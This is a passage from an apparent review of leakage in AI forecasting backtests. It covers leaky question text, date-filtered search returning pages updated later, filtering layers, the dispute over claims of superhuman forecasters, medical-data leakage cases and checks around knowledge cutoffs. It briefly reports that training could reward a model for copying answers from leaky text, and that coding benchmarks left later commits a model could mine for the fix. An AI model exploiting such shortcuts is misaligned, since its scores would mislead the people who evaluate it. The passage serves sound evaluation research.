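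Chandak and colleagues did not repeat the search for the training data because of the cost. If 30% of the dates in that data were also off by more than a month, about 15,700 of the 52,183 training questions would be affected. The true share could be quite different, because another model wrote the training questions from other outlets' articles. Some of the affected questions may come with articles that contain the answer, and training on these questions could reward the model for copying from the articles, as the leaky backgrounds rewarded it for copying from the question.

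Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that news outlets report some events late, especially scientific breakthroughs, which makes the questions easier. They argue that late reporting should not affect comparisons between models. But one model's training data may be recent enough to include an April event that newspapers covered in June, while an older model has to forecast it.

The month's gap applies to the articles, but the question itself can contain later information. The prompt specifies an opening date at least a few days before the article appeared, so the background may describe the situation only days before the event. In the question about Ukraine, the background mentions that parliament has scheduled a vote on a new prime minister, while the newest article a forecaster can see dates from mid-June. If nobody knew about the vote by then, the forecaster learns from the question that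 the current prime minister is about to leave office.

### What removing the answer leaves behind

Searching a question's text for the exact answer can find a person's name but not a description of that person. One of Chandak and colleagues' sample questions asks who will give Harvard a week to hand over records about its exchange visitor programme. The answer is Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. His name does not appear in the question, but the background mentions that the secretary of state periodically sends universities directives about such programmes.

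The paper presents this question as an example of how the model's reasoning improved. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, with a probability of 0.95, after retrieving articles that described her earlier demands on Harvard. Late in training, it switched to Rubio, with a probability of 0.7, on the grounds that the background pointed to the secretary of state. It had become better at finding hints in the question. One example can't show how common this is, but leakage removal should prevent this kind of shortcut.

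The search may also have missed some questions that contain the answer. Another sample asks which country will receive water under the Lesotho–Botswana Transfer Scheme, and the answer is Botswana. Chandak and colleagues write that the model checks the title, among other parts, for leaks, but in their prompt they tell it to leave the title alone. The final search for the exact answer should still have caught "Botswana". The paper shortens its samples, so the full version of the question may not have this fault.

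The repair can create a new clue. For example, a question might ask who will win an election for mayor and mention in its background that the mayor, Anna Reed, is running again. If a challenger wins, the text contains no leak and stays as it is. If Reed wins, her name is the answer, so the model has to replace it with something vaguer, or the program discards the question. In the finished dataset, any candidate whose full name appears in the text has lost. A model trained on enough of these questions could learn to rule out everyone the background names, although in live forecasting the incumbent is often the right choice. Chandak and colleagues do not report whether this happened. A tester could avoid it by naming either all the candidates or none.

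None of these repairs changes which events become questions. The Harvard question still reveals that someone will set a one-week deadline, whatever its background contains. A question in the final test set about the name of an actress's new AI voice service reveals that she will launch one. Chandak and colleagues reviewed the test questions by hand and rejected any that had several correct answers, had not yet resolved, were only of local interest or had an answer that was already well known. The rule about local interest would probably have removed the question about the trash can in Detroit. But an event can matter to millions of people even if nobody would have asked about it beforehand, and the only reliable way to exclude such events is to write the questions before they happen.

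## Date-filtered web search and the timestamps on retrieved pages

Many forecasting systems search the web for recent news. In a backtest, testers usually use a date filter to exclude pages published after the as-of date. The model writes a query, the tester's software adds the as-of date (on Google, by typing "before:" and then the date), and the search engine leaves out every page to which it assigns a later date.

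The filter checks a page's date, but the page's text may have been edited after that date. Suppose the local council published a page about the Harrow Bridge closure in January 2025 and added "Now open" in May. A search limited to dates before 1 March can still return the page because of its January date, and the model then reads the May text.

### How often the filter fails

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used 393 questions from Metaculus tournaments, with each question's opening date as the as-of date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the researchers collected about 100 pages per question from each of two search engines, Google and DuckDuckGo. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions.

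A second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then rated each page's leakage from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it contained nothing from after the as-of date, or only something irrelevant such as a newer copyright notice. The table gives the share of questions with at least one page at each level.

| Page's score | What the page gives away | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Later information on the topic, even if it doesn't help | 98.5% | 98.2% |
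| 2 or more | At least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more | At least strong evidence, or part of the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained something from after the as-of date. On Google, the share was 46% for questions opened in 2021 and 27% for those opened in 2025, probably because the pages found for older questions had more time to change. The as-of date was the question's opening date, which is the strictest a tester could choose. A forecast made halfway through the period a question is open could fairly use some of the information counted as leaked here.

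Two people scored 134 pages to check the judge. They agreed with it on 76% of the pages, counting scores of 0 and 1 as the same. Of the 23 pages the judge scored 4, they scored 18 as 4 and five as 3, so the figures for direct answers may be somewhat too high.

False alarms on harmless pages could distort the results more. Of the 68 pages that the people scored 0 or 1, the judge gave one a 3. If it made that mistake on 1% of harmless pages, it would wrongly flag 63% of questions whose 100 pages were all harmless. A sample of 68 pages is too small to establish an error rate that low, so the 71% and 81% figures are less certain than the number of pages suggests.

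### How later information gets in

The simplest cause is that websites update their pages. In November 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date-filtered search returned a database of launches that went online in 2017 but now lists launches up to 2023. Alur and colleagues found the same problem with Wikipedia. They asked a search service about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi with a cutoff of 21 July 2024, and its answer included his rating passing 2,800 in December 2024.

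The material around an article can change even if the article itself does not. For the missile question, the search also returned a 2016 article with nothing newer in its main text, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Live price displays cause a similar problem. When Alur and colleagues asked about shares in the fashion company Tapestry, again with a cutoff in July 2024, they received a price from July 2025.

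Other pages carry a false date. For a question opened in November 2021 on whether another state would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentions that Finland joined in 2023. Checking the date printed on each page would not have excluded this one.

A page can also give the answer away by what it leaves out. Another question, opened in October 2021, asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, with no war on it, so a reader could infer that the answer was No. El Lahib and colleagues never give such a page more than a 3, since an omission is weaker evidence than a statement. (This page should have been easy to catch, because its web address contains "2025/06".)

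### What leaking pages do to a score

El Lahib and colleagues also tested how much the leaks help a forecaster. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast each of 93 yes-or-no questions with different sets of pages found through Google. The questions opened in 2025, after the model's training data ended.

| Pages shown to the model | Average number | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
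| Clean pages (score 0) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Fewer than five leaking pages more than halved the mean score. But the researchers had picked these 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, so a backtest on ordinary questions would gain less. If 41% of questions have such a page, and leaks make no difference to the rest, the average gain is

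0.41 × (0.242 − 0.108) = 0.055

That is still more than the 0.030 by which Halawi and colleagues' system trailed the human crowd.

The true effect could be smaller. A real search would mix the leaking pages with dozens of clean ones, which El Lahib and colleagues did not test. Their judge was also given the correct answer when it scored the pages, so it may have favoured pages that happened to point to that answer. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times, as the researchers acknowledge.

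On the other hand, the instructions probably made the model less likely to rely on a page reporting that the event had happened. They included a warning that the search results might be unreliable and a statement that the conditions for resolution "have not yet been satisfied".

The clean pages barely improved the score, but search made a large difference in Alur and colleagues' live test. On 64 markets that were still open when their system made its forecasts, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. A backtest without search would therefore avoid the leaks but would be a poor measure of how well the full system forecasts.

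### Ranking by a present-day search engine

A page with the right date and unchanged text can still leak information through its place in the search results. When Google limits a search to pages from before 2020, it ranks them with today's software, which reflects what has become important since. If an engineer becomes famous for reopening the Harrow Bridge, an old interview with her might appear at the top of a search limited to pages from before 1 March, even though nobody had reason to look for it then.

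Paleka and colleagues give several likely examples of leakage in date-filtered search. They searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages dated before 2020, a year before the attack on the US Capitol. The first result had a false date, and the second explained how the Electoral College works. A search for "wuhan" before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

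For comparison, they searched for two dates with results limited to before 2022. "October 7", the date of Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023, returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned nothing about the battle.

These examples are suggestive, but nobody has a record of what Google would have shown at the time. The article on the Electoral College also has an innocent explanation, since Congress usually counts the electoral votes on 6 January.

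A present-day search engine's ranking can reflect events after the as-of date even when the pages contain nothing that recent, so checking the text of each page would not reveal the problem. An archive frozen at the as-of date, which El Lahib and colleagues recommend, has the same weakness if a present-day search engine ranks its contents. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word counts or with older language models, but this may make the search much worse.

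### The 2024 Center for AI Safety forecaster

The best-known dispute over a backtest with web search began in 2024, when Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, published the four-page report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Within two days, over 500,000 people or accounts had viewed a Twitter thread that credited AI with forecasting "at a superhuman level".

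nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, objected that this report and three similar papers had presented their results carelessly and misled the public. They work at FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, and disclosed that they had a commercial interest in the matter.

Phan and colleagues used a second filter alongside the date filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter can miss leaks and, even when it works, can make the model's forecasting look better than it is. Suppose a newspaper reported in February 2025 that the Harrow Bridge would stay shut for years, then updated the article when the bridge reopened in May. A live forecaster on 1 March would have read the February version and might have been misled by it. In the backtest, the filter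 removes the whole article because of the update, so the mistaken report never reaches the model.

These criticisms do not establish how much leakage contributed to the Center's result, but live contests from the same period give some reason to doubt that result. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of the best bots finished 11.3 points behind the professionals in Metaculus' contest for the third quarter of 2024, and 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Those contests did not test the Center's system, but they make it less likely that AI forecasters in general had overtaken the best humans by then.

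The gap between AI and superforecasters has since nearly closed. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had reached parity. The claim is based on questions that were still open when the models answered them, so answers leaked through search results cannot explain it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts used for comparison all date from a single exercise in 2024.

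### Filtering in layers

Newer systems also place a language model between the search engine and the forecaster. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses four layers of protection:

- The search engine, Brave, applies a date filter.
- A model reads each result and drops it if the text contains later information.
- Data tools, such as those for share prices, return no values from after the as-of date.
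- The system blocks web addresses that appear in the question, since those pages may show the outcome.

Murphy then had a different model audit 2,272 search results that had passed the date filter. The auditor classified 341 of them (15%) as containing leaks. The second layer removed 320 of these, leaving 21 among the roughly 1,375 results it kept (1.5%), but it also removed 577 of the 1,931 results the auditor classified as clean (30%). No human checked these classifications, and both models made mistakes. The second layer dropped a page about Dijon's usual summer weather because it mentioned "June 2025", and the auditor flagged a page about Ethiopia because of the date in a link's title.

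A data series cut off at the as-of date may still contain figures that the source revised later. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which restated several years of earnings. Many databases no longer carry the original numbers.

In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) combine a date filter with a model that screens the search results without seeing the question or the answer. They audited 10,000 of the results that passed and found leaks in 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. If more than about 0.3% of the unflagged results had contained leaks, that sample would probably have included one, so the true share of leaks is unlikely to be much higher than 1.7%.

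They also measured how the second filter affects scores. Four models answered 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, they scored 41 to 45 without search, 56 to 61 using saved search results with both filters applied, and 72 to 73 with the date filter alone. Removing the second filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points, while the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main benchmark were only 11 points apart.

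Not all of that difference is leakage, because the second filter also removed material that a live forecaster could have read. It kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and its instructions excluded schedules and predictions about later dates.

A date-based filter can't prevent leakage when the question's own date is wrong. One of Ma and colleagues' questions asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix. Its recorded resolution date was 8 June, so models could read pages dated up to 7 June, including a report of the finished race. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex answered correctly in all three attempts on a setting where it found this report, but scored zero on another where it answered without searching.

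Alur and colleagues check for leaks after the forecast is made. They had a model review 4,411 search responses, and it flagged 236. After checking 502 responses by hand, they estimate that about 1.65% of all responses contained leaks. This estimate is probably too low because they assume the model catches 64% of leaks, based on the 16 of 25 it caught in the hand-checked sample. Flagged responses made up 16% of that sample but only 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the model catches.

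A better estimate includes unflagged leaks. The hand check found leaks in 9 of 421 unflagged responses and 16 of 81 flagged ones. At those rates, the full set would contain about 89 unflagged leaks and 47 flagged ones, together 3.1% of all responses.

Alur and colleagues also tested whether the leaks affected their system's score on ForecastBench questions. The score was 0.1159 originally, 0.1161 when they removed every flagged response, and 0.1166 in what they call the worst case, where they replaced the forecast with 0.5 on any question with at least five flags. This is good evidence that the flagged leaks did little to improve the score, but weaker evidence about the leaks that were missed. The worst case also leaves the forecasts unchanged on questions with one to four flags, although a single page can reveal the answer.

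### From pages to questions

A leakage rate between 1% and 2% sounds negligible, but it is a rate per search result, and a forecaster reads many results for each question. If a share r of pages leak, independently of one another, the chance of meeting at least one leak in n pages is

1 − (1 − r)^n

With r at 1.4%, the chance rises quickly.

| Pages read per question | Chance of at least one leak |
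|---|---|
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 51% |
| 100 | 76% |

Leaks tend to cluster, because an event that makes the news changes many pages at once. Murphy's audit covers 76 questions with web searches, with an average of about 18 kept results per question. The formula predicts that 24% of those questions would have at least one leak, and 14 of them (18%) did.

Many leaks are harmless. On the 93 questions in El Lahib and colleagues' forecasting test, two or three of roughly 100 pages revealed the answer, though far more contained information from after the cutoff date. The share of questions with a leak is therefore an upper bound on the share of forecasts that benefited from one.

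The leakage rate also depends on which model does the searching. With gpt-oss-120b, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.108 on their prediction-market questions, better than with any other model they tried and better than the market's 0.111. They then found that 17% of the model's search queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and dismissed the score as illusory.

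## Patient records and other machine-learning datasets with the same fault

Leakage was a problem in data mining long before language models were used for forecasting. In *Leakage in data mining*, Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and Stitelman point to several public competitions where it had caused controversy. They advise modellers to define exactly what a model is meant to predict, and then to keep the data it learns from separate from the data it has to predict, which they call "learn-predict separation".

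The separation must also hold in time. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) had already stated this rule in *Medical Data Mining*. If a model makes a prediction at time t and the outcome settles at t + Δt, every input must have the value observed by time t, unaffected by later updates. In a backtest, t is the as-of date. Later updates are hard to exclude because many databases overwrite old values.

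Rosset and colleagues encountered this problem in their own work at IBM. To predict which companies would buy IBM's products, they used each company's history up to a fixed date, such as the end of 2006, and its purchases over the following year. They then added text from the companies' websites, which were available only in their current form. Companies that had bought a product such as WebSphere often mentioned it on their sites, so the word seemed to predict a purchase that had already happened. The team deleted the obvious product names by hand but warned that subtler leaks could remain. The same problem occurs when a date-filtered search returns a page that was updated after the cutoff.

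Testing a model on data held back from training doesn't catch this kind of fault, because the held-back data usually has it too.

### Patient numbers in the KDD Cup 2008

For the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, Siemens Medical Solutions supplied breast X-rays from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Its software had marked suspicious spots on the images and described each with 117 numbers. One task was to rank the spots by how likely they were to be cancerous. The other was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry.

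Each patient also had an identification number, which should have been meaningless. In *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008), Perlich, Melville and colleagues describe how their winning team plotted the numbers against the diagnoses and found four groups.

| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
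| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

The team chose the cutoff of 4,870,000 after seeing the diagnoses, so the pattern could have been a coincidence. But it also held in the competition's test data.

Perlich and colleagues guessed that the data came from several institutions, perhaps a screening centre with few cancer patients and a treatment hospital with many. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases. The patient ID numbers therefore indicated which batch a patient came from, and the batches had very different cancer rates. A forecasting benchmark would have the same fault if its makers added questions from another platform to get more Yes answers and left the platform's name in the records.

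The ranking task scored models on the average share of cancer patients they found at rates of 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms per image. Adding the number group to a simple model raised its score from 0.0834 to 0.0882 out of a possible 0.1, which means the average share it found rose from 83% to 88%. The gain of 0.0048 is slightly larger than the winning team's final lead over the runner-up (0.0933 to 0.089), although other refinements also contributed to that lead.

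The effect on the other task was much larger. Without the patient numbers, the team's models typically placed a cancer patient among the first 200 or so people they ranked as healthy. With the numbers, the first cancer patient appeared at around position 1,100. The team submitted a list of 1,020 patients and won by a wide margin.

Deleting the patient numbers would not have fixed the data. Perlich and colleagues suspected that the images also differed between batches, for example because machines had different settings. They tested this by predicting a patient's group from the 117 measurements, using only non-cancerous spots so that signs of cancer could not reveal the group. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.865 for the group with the lowest patient numbers and 0.75 for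 the group with the highest.

They concluded that every entrant had probably benefited from the leak without knowing it. The experiment shows that the data contained the leaked information, but not how much of it the other entries used. Autocast had a similar weakness, because deleting a question's closing time would still have left the date of the last crowd forecast in the record.

In *Predictive Models on Random Data*, an interview on the Data Skeptic podcast, Perlich defends using the patient number. She says she would not have built a product for Siemens that way, but that including the number was the only way to prove something was badly wrong with the data.

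### Deleted answers and missing customers

The same team won a second medical contest in 2008, run by INFORMS, a society for operations research. Entrants had to identify the hospital records of patients with pneumonia. The organisers deleted the pneumonia codes from the records but nothing else. If a patient had no other conditions, the record was still marked as medical but listed no medical condition. In the test data, every such record belonged to a patient with pneumonia.

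Rosset and colleagues estimate that this clue alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's whole entry scored 0.83. Their own entry scored 0.88 with or without the feature they had built to capture the clue, apparently because their software had picked it up from other features. OpenForesight's leakage removal carries a similar risk, because it rewrites a name in the background only when that name is the answer.

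Perlich's interview includes an example from research at Amazon that used customers' spending on everything else to predict who would buy jewellery. The model rated customers who had spent nothing on anything else as extremely likely to buy it. Customers enter the database only by buying something, so those with no other purchases must have bought jewellery. The same logic reveals the answer to a question that has resolved while its deadline is still in the future.

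### The hour of a blood test

Timing can also predict an outcome even when the data contain no mistakes. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For each of 272 types of laboratory test, they picked one of a patient's tests at random and used it to predict whether the patient would be alive three years after the study year ended.

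They compared two kinds of information about a laboratory test, each added to the patient's age, sex and race. One was the result, including whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The other was the timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same type, if there was one. Either kind improved the prediction for 174 types of test, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%).

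White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be. An abnormal count can indicate infection, leukaemia or other illness, so a normal result should be good news.

| White blood cell count | Alive at follow-up |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low, at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
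| High, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. A test ordered at 4 am usually means the patient is already in hospital or somebody is worried, and the time of the order reflects that worry even if the result is normal. Being in hospital explains only part of the pattern. A doctor may also be reacting to things that never reach the database, such as how the patient looks.

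Simply having a test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 test types, after allowing for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test had lower survival for 211 of these types and higher survival for 22, including cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

### Whether the timing is leakage

A doctor who wants a risk estimate at 5 am can legitimately use the time of the 4 am test, because it is already in the record and indicates the same thing as it did in the old data. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat such patterns as noise, and that modeling them explicitly can improve predictions.

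The answer changes if the hospital wants a warning before anyone suspects the patient is ill. At that point nobody has ordered a test, so a model that depends on the order can only repeat the doctor's suspicion. The signal would also stop being informative if the hospital began testing every patient at 4 am.

*REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives two examples of inputs that leak the label. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a US hospital-records software company, used antibiotics as an input, and a study of high blood pressure used blood-pressure drugs. Doctors often prescribe these drugs because they already suspect or know about the illness. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) points out that judging whether an input is legitimate depends on the problem and requires knowledge of the field.

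For forecasting questions, the intended use is usually clear, because a backtest stands in for a live forecast. Like the 4 am blood test, a jump in trading on the Harrow Bridge market in February may show that somebody has learned something relevant. A backtest dated 1 March can use that jump, because anyone forecasting that day could have seen it. The market's lifetime trading total is leakage, because it includes trades made in May.

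Some medical researchers exclude records from the period just before a diagnosis, when the doctor may already suspect the disease. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a Brazilian study, removed everything from the 12 months before a patient's first recorded diagnosis of heart failure. This is safe only if researchers remove the same months from the comparison patients' records. Otherwise, a record that stops early indicates heart failure, just as an as-of date calculated from a question's actual close can indicate a Yes.

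### Hospital codes and other recent cases

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the diagnosis codes that US hospitals use for billing. Staff can revise these codes during a patient's stay and finalise them only after discharge, yet many clinical researchers still make the basic mistake of using them to predict what will happen during that stay.

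To show the effect, Ramadan and colleagues trained models on the codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or medication. They used 422,534 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database, and 2% of these admissions ended in death. The best model predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.976, which beat published models that used many more kinds of data. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among its strongest predictors.

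The researchers had split the admissions by date and kept patients from the training set out of the test set. The leak was inside each record, so these precautions did not remove it.

They then reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current stay, 37 (40%) used that stay's diagnosis codes, even though the documentation for both databases warns against it. The review doesn't show how much each study's score depended on the leak, and some codes describe long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which doctors would have known about from the start.

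A field's name can also be misleading about when its value became available. Hospital staff mark some diagnoses as "present on admission" only after assigning the codes, so the mark may not be available for a prediction made on the first day. Ramadan and colleagues recommend dating each value by when the hospital's system stored it, and stating in the paper where each type of input came from and when it became available.

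The order of processing also matters. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), which predicts how students will do from their activity on a learning platform, requires researchers to remove later records before they calculate any totals or averages. If a tester averages all the crowd forecasts on the Harrow Bridge question and then attaches the average to a record dated 1 March, the average will include forecasts from May, and filtering by date afterwards cannot remove them.

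Some leaks don't involve time. *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of autism screening models, examines public datasets in which a questionnaire score determines whether a person is labeled autistic. A model that receives the questionnaire answers can predict the label just by reconstructing the scoring rule. ForecastBench did something similar when it gave models a crowd forecast and then scored them against a later one.

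Coding benchmarks had a fault much closer to that of a backtest. A typical task gives a model a software project as it stood before someone fixed a bug, and asks the model to fix the bug. In 2025, researchers found that some test environments still contained later commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, so a model could find the real fix by searching them. A backtest would have the same fault if it restored a question's original wording but left later edits in the same record.

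### Checks that carry over to forecasting questions

Ramadan and colleagues' test with codes alone applies directly to forecasting. A tester can train a simple model on a benchmark's metadata, without the questions' text or any news, and see how well it predicts the answers. Paleka and colleagues' classifier did something similar using the questions' wording. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

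A model's good score from metadata doesn't prove leakage, since some metadata is legitimately useful. The tester therefore needs a second model that receives only the values available on the as-of date. The first model's advantage over the second measures the leak.

In the 1,000-question example used for Autocast's closing dates, always forecasting the base rate scored 0.21, and a rule that used the date each question closed scored 0.055. If every forecast is instead dated to the day the question opened, no live forecaster could have known the closing date, so the whole 0.155 difference is leakage.

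Another check is to remove one field at a time and measure how much the score worsens. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) uses a variant that sets one input to its average value for every test case and then measures accuracy again. The results can mislead. Suppose each of the 1,000 records contains a deadline, a closing date and the date of the last crowd forecast. Suppose also that the last two dates are the same, and that either one reveals something only if a model can compare it with the deadline.

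| Fields removed | Best score from the remaining metadata |
|---|---|
| None | 0.055 |
| Closing date | 0.055 |
| Date of last crowd forecast | 0.055 |
| Deadline | 0.21 |
| Closing date and date of last crowd forecast | 0.21 |

Removing either leaking date alone does not change the model's advantage, because the other one gives the same information. Removing the deadline eliminates the advantage, so the deadline seems to be the leak, even though it is the one date that a live forecaster could have seen. The tester has to remove related fields together and find out when each one got its value.

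Testing whether each field predicts the answer by itself would also miss this leak, which lies in the gap between two dates. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package that checks biomedical data for leakage, has the same limitation. Its scan of single variables can miss indirect clues. It can also scan several variables together, but that scan may flag ordinary predictive information.

A score that is too good is a reason to suspect leakage, and so is a single field that dominates a model's predictions. Perlich would assume that any stock-market prediction model with an AUC above 0.55 had something wrong with it. In *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025), a study of students dropping out of engineering courses, implausibly perfect results led to the discovery of two administrative variables recorded after the outcome.

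An unexpected jump in a model's score can also be a sign of leakage. In the pneumonia contest, one of Rosset and colleagues' models improved from 0.80 to 0.88 when they treated the number of conditions in a record as categories instead of a quantity, which let the model handle "no conditions" separately from the other counts. If a forecasting model improves sharply after someone adds a field for the number of days a question stayed open, the tester should check that field for leakage before crediting the model.

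When one field predicts the outcome far better than the others, that is weaker evidence of leakage in forecasting questions than in many other datasets, because even a leak-free crowd forecast from the as-of date should outperform most other fields. Small leaks may also go unnoticed. The patient numbers improved the KDD Cup ranking score by only about 6%, which would have looked like an ordinary refinement if the team had not plotted them.

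All of these checks depend on what the makers of a dataset kept. According to *bioLeak*'s documentation, no audit can reconstruct a grouping variable missing from the data. If a benchmark's makers publish the actual closing dates but discard the original deadlines, an outsider may be unable to tell which questions resolved early.

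## Measuring leakage from resolution dates on ForecastBench

Testers usually check whether a model's training data contained the outcomes of a benchmark's questions by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its knowledge cutoff. The training data could include the earlier outcomes but not the later ones, so testers treat a better score on the earlier questions as a sign of leakage. Checks on the benchmark's metadata cannot detect this kind of leakage.

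*LiveCodeBench* (2024) applied this check to programming problems, dating each by its release. One of DeepSeek's models did much worse on problems released after August 2023, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did worse on those released after its official cutoff. The drops appeared mainly on problems from one site, LeetCode. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, similarly compares models' accuracy without search tools before and after their cutoffs. It treats better results before the cutoff as its clearest evidence that such tests can overstate forecasting ability.

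In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models in the comparison scored lower, by 6 to 24 percentage points, on 56 puzzles posted after the cutoff than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the gap arose because the models had seen the older puzzles or because the newer ones were harder.

### Models that failed without any answers to remember

Zhang and Stadie tested the check on questions where it should find nothing. They took 1,646 resolved yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench's archive, all from forecasting platforms rather than generated from templates. For each of five leading models, they kept only the questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff, split them at the median resolution date, and compared the earlier half with the later half.

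They scored each forecast against the crowd. If c is a crowd forecast recorded before the question resolved, P the model's forecast and y the outcome, the score is

(c − y)² − (P − y)²

A positive score means that the model beat the crowd. This partly adjusts for periods in which events were hard for everyone to predict.

Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The standard check would have wrongly flagged GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 for memorizing outcomes that had not yet happened when their training data ended.

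Zhang and Stadie attribute this to recency, the fair advantage of having fresh knowledge. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so the model tends to forecast better close to its cutoff, even if it has never seen an outcome.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which was not significant. It had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period, from March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on that period, every gap was between 0.001 and 0.017, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap therefore depended on the period tested. This also suggests that the published cutoffs were roughly right, since a model trained on data from after its published cutoff should have kept an advantage.

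The mix of questions also changed over time, which may have contributed to the gap. In a later experiment on the same collection, 17% to 18% of the questions used from before April 2026 resolved Yes, compared with 35.5% of those after. The gap did not come from leakage, whether it was caused by recency or by the mix of questions.

### Why more questions would not help

Let g be the number of days from a model's cutoff to a question's resolution, so that g is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie write the average Brier score as

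m(g) = m₀(g) − L(g)

Here m is the observed loss, m₀ is the loss the model would have had using only legitimate knowledge, and L is the reduction due to leakage. After the cutoff L is zero, so the tester observes m₀ directly. Before the cutoff, the tester observes only m₀ − L, and both terms are unknown.

Suppose a model scores 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.18 after it. The table gives three explanations.

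| Explanation | Honest loss before cutoff | Leakage | Observed before | Observed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresher knowledge, no leakage | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Leakage, no effect of recency | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Harder questions before the cutoff, more leakage | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further information, the average leakage could be anything from 0 to 1 − m, which is 0.88 in this example. The upper end is unrealistic, because an honest forecaster would have to be certain and wrong every time. But scoring more questions only makes the estimate of 0.12 more precise and does not narrow the range.

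Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a test is free of leakage. If the earlier questions were harder, leakage could have made up the difference. This weakens the reasoning in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), a study of how well models pick out promising drug targets. Without search tools, the models' AUC changed by only −0.007 after their cutoffs, and the study argues that a score dependent on remembered trials would have dropped. It does mention that imprecise cutoffs could hide a drop, as could trials announced before the cutoff that started after it.

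Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed in *Test of Time* that rewording can also remove the drop. They had a language model write 1,643 questions from physics and mathematics papers and tested eight models on them. Accuracy was about two percentage points higher after the cutoff than before it. When they instead blanked out words in the abstracts of some of the same papers, most results showed a small drop. They also had a model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked, and the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared.

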